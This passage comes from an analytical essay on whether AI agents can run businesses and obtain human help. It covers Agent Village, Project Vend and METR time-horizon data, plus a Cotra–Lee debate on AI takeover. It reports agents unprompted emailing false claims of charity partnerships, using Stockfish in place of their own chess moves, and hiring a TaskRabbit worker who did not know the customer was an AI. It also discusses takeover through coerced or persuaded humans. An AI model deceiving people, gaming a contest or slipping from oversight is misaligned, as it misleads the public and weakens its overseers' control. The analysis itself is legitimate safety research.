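Tekofsky writes that the Village agents "needed less and less assistance over time". Between July and September 2025, the staff stepped in only to set new goals, or when agents seemed to give up or hit technical problems they could not solve. The later models were also more productive. When the agents built a digital museum, Claude Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made eight. o3 had imagined that it had a phone and a budget, and the staff had not seen GPT-5.2 make that kind of mistake.

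Anthropic had expected better tools and models to fix many of the shop's failures, and losing weeks largely disappeared in the second phase. In June 2026, Petersson estimated that AI was zero years away from replacing people in running a vending business, about two years away for a company like Walmart and about five for health care. These are rough guesses from someone whose company builds such businesses, and he acknowledged that the agents do best when the operation is simple.

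The failures of early 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do now. A common measure of progress is the "time horizon", which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. Length is measured by the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes. For example, an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours.

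In March 2025, shortly before the fundraiser began, the longest 50% time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It finds that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth in time horizons is more certain than the exact number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error of that size, the true value of a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.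 The same error would shift the older figures in the same direction, so the improvement since 2025 would remain.

A more serious criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research to calculate that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. These times are shorter than METR's partly because the 80% standard is stricter, and partly because METR times skilled programmers who may not specialise in the task, whereas a specialist could sometimes finish it ten times faster.

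OpenAI's own figures allow a fairer comparison. In October 2026, its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests they had an even chance of completing real research that would take a person perhaps two or three hours. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing certain kinds of code. Running a shop or a fundraiser is probably more like this messy work than like METR's tasks. But even two or three hours is a large improvement on the spring of 2025, when o1 tried for six days to email a press release and failed.

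Longer time horizons mainly reduce agents' need for people to steer and rescue them. They do much less to reduce the need for people to do physical work or for an audience to give money. The more capable agents of 2026 still found few donors, and Andon Labs' stores need more workers than its first refrigerator did.

AI would need robots to replace people's physical work, and Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon that will happen. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, partly because she believes robots' main weakness is their "brains", which are improving quickly. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. Six years before the debate, he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't, although the company that makes them has grown. He expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with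 people doing the rest. The office shop already worked a little like this, since customers used a self-checkout but a person carried in the drinks.

### Harm without help

Agents can do some harm without people's help. Tekofsky points out that nobody prompted the Village agents to send out false claims about partnerships with charities. People had given the agents the goal and the email accounts, but the agents needed no help to send the emails. Few of the emails reached anyone, so the damage was small.

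The emails also show that when an agent rarely needs help, people have less reason to look at what it is doing. In spring 2025, the viewers and staff who helped the agents were watching closely enough to notice mistakes, such as an invented email address. By autumn the agents needed less help, and the staff discovered the false claims only after the agents had emailed them. Similarly, in the agents' chess tournament, the staff found that the only wins by checkmate had come from agents that used Stockfish, a powerful chess program, instead of choosing their own moves.

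The staff responded by telling the agents not to send unsolicited messages, and later required approval. People can therefore replace the supervision that comes with helping, but they have to do so deliberately. In the Village, they did it only after something had gone wrong.

### Help is easy to get

Agents in both experiments got help without threatening or deceiving anyone. A viewer gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the idea for its profile picture without being asked, and Claudius could hire physical labour by the hour under its instructions. If agents can get help this easily, needing it may not limit them much.

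Cotra makes a related argument about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people. She thinks it matters greatly whether sustaining an AI population takes a million people or only a thousand. Once it takes only thousands or hundreds, she argues, "coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough. Her low numbers are for a future in which millions of robots already do most of the physical work, not for the present.

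Lee accepts part of this. He thinks an AI could in theory direct a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as it tells them, perhaps a decade or more before robots can replace those people. But he believes this would take tens of millions of people, and he doubts they would put up with it. Andon Market is a very small test of that doubt. Luna's employees work for it willingly, but at least one ignores some of its instructions.

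An AI might also persuade people to help. After Lee argued in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that AI was unlikely to take over, commenters discussed the lack of robots that can repair power lines and underground cables. One reader replied that humans may not be a safe "air gap", a term for keeping a computer physically separate from any network, because people often act on false beliefs that others have spread, as in the Pizzagate conspiracy theory and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Another reader answered that such movements consist mostly of true believers who enjoy belonging to a group. This reader questioned whether software could create such a movement from nothing, but conceded that a bot on a forum could have started the QAnon conspiracy theory.

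The fundraiser and the shop do not settle this argument, because none of the agents tried to build a movement. But an AI can hire people without one. The TaskRabbit worker GPT-4 hired did not need to believe in the customer's cause or even know that the customer was an AI.

### What willing helpers can't tell us

The people in these experiments were unusually willing to help. Viewers of the Village knew they were talking to AI agents and mostly came because they enjoyed it. The shop's customers worked for the company that made Claudius, and Andon Labs' staff tested AI agents for a living. Their goodwill is weak evidence of how people would treat an AI that hid what it was or clearly meant harm.

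People who had not chosen to take part could be much less friendly. Rob Pike was furious about the thank-you email a Village agent sent him. Willison sympathised, arguing that thanks from an AI system "can't possibly feel meaningful". If many people share that view, an AI that tells strangers it is an AI when it approaches them may struggle to find volunteers.

An AI that hid what it was would lose the donors who give because an AI is asking, and such people were the main source of the fundraiser's money. But it would probably lose few of the workers it could hire, because a painter or courier has little reason to ask whether a customer is human. The TaskRabbit worker is one example, and some of Luna's job applicants also began the hiring process without knowing that Luna was an AI.

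Even so, none of these agents found workers entirely by itself. Researchers gave GPT-4 a debit card, AI Digest gave the Village agents Google accounts, and Andon Labs provided the lease, money and employment contracts for Luna's store. Labour was easy to buy once a person or company had supplied the money and a legal identity. An AI acting alone would have to obtain these by fraud or find an accomplice.

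This obstacle is much smaller for an AI working for a criminal, who can supply the accounts and the starting money. The experiments therefore make Anthropic's concern about criminals using agents more plausible than the idea of an AI secretly hiring its own workforce. They don't rule out secret hiring, because no one gave an agent that task and left it to find the accounts and money itself.

An agent that hires people has to keep paying them. In spring 2025 Claudius was losing money and would eventually have been unable to pay its restockers. A profitable agent can keep buying help indefinitely. Better models may therefore be able to buy more labour, even as they need less advice. Anthropic wrote that once models can reliably make money, it matters more that their aims match human interests.

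In its report on the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic noted that an AI-run business in the office had become "surprisingly normal". Once the novelty has gone, people may donate less to an AI out of curiosity, but they may also be less inclined to question its orders, which could make help easier to get. Anthropic suggested further research on this change but did not measure its effects.

To make the wider debate more concrete, Cotra proposes that researchers map everything AI systems need, from chip factories to power plants, count the people still required to keep it all running, and track that number over time. A shop run by an agent could keep a similar record on a small scale, listing the hours of human work, how easily the agent could have hired someone else, and whether the workers knew they were working for an AI. The last two would be harder to establish for an agent that hires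 strangers than they were at Anthropic's shop, where Andon Labs was the only supplier and all its staff knew the shopkeeper was an AI.
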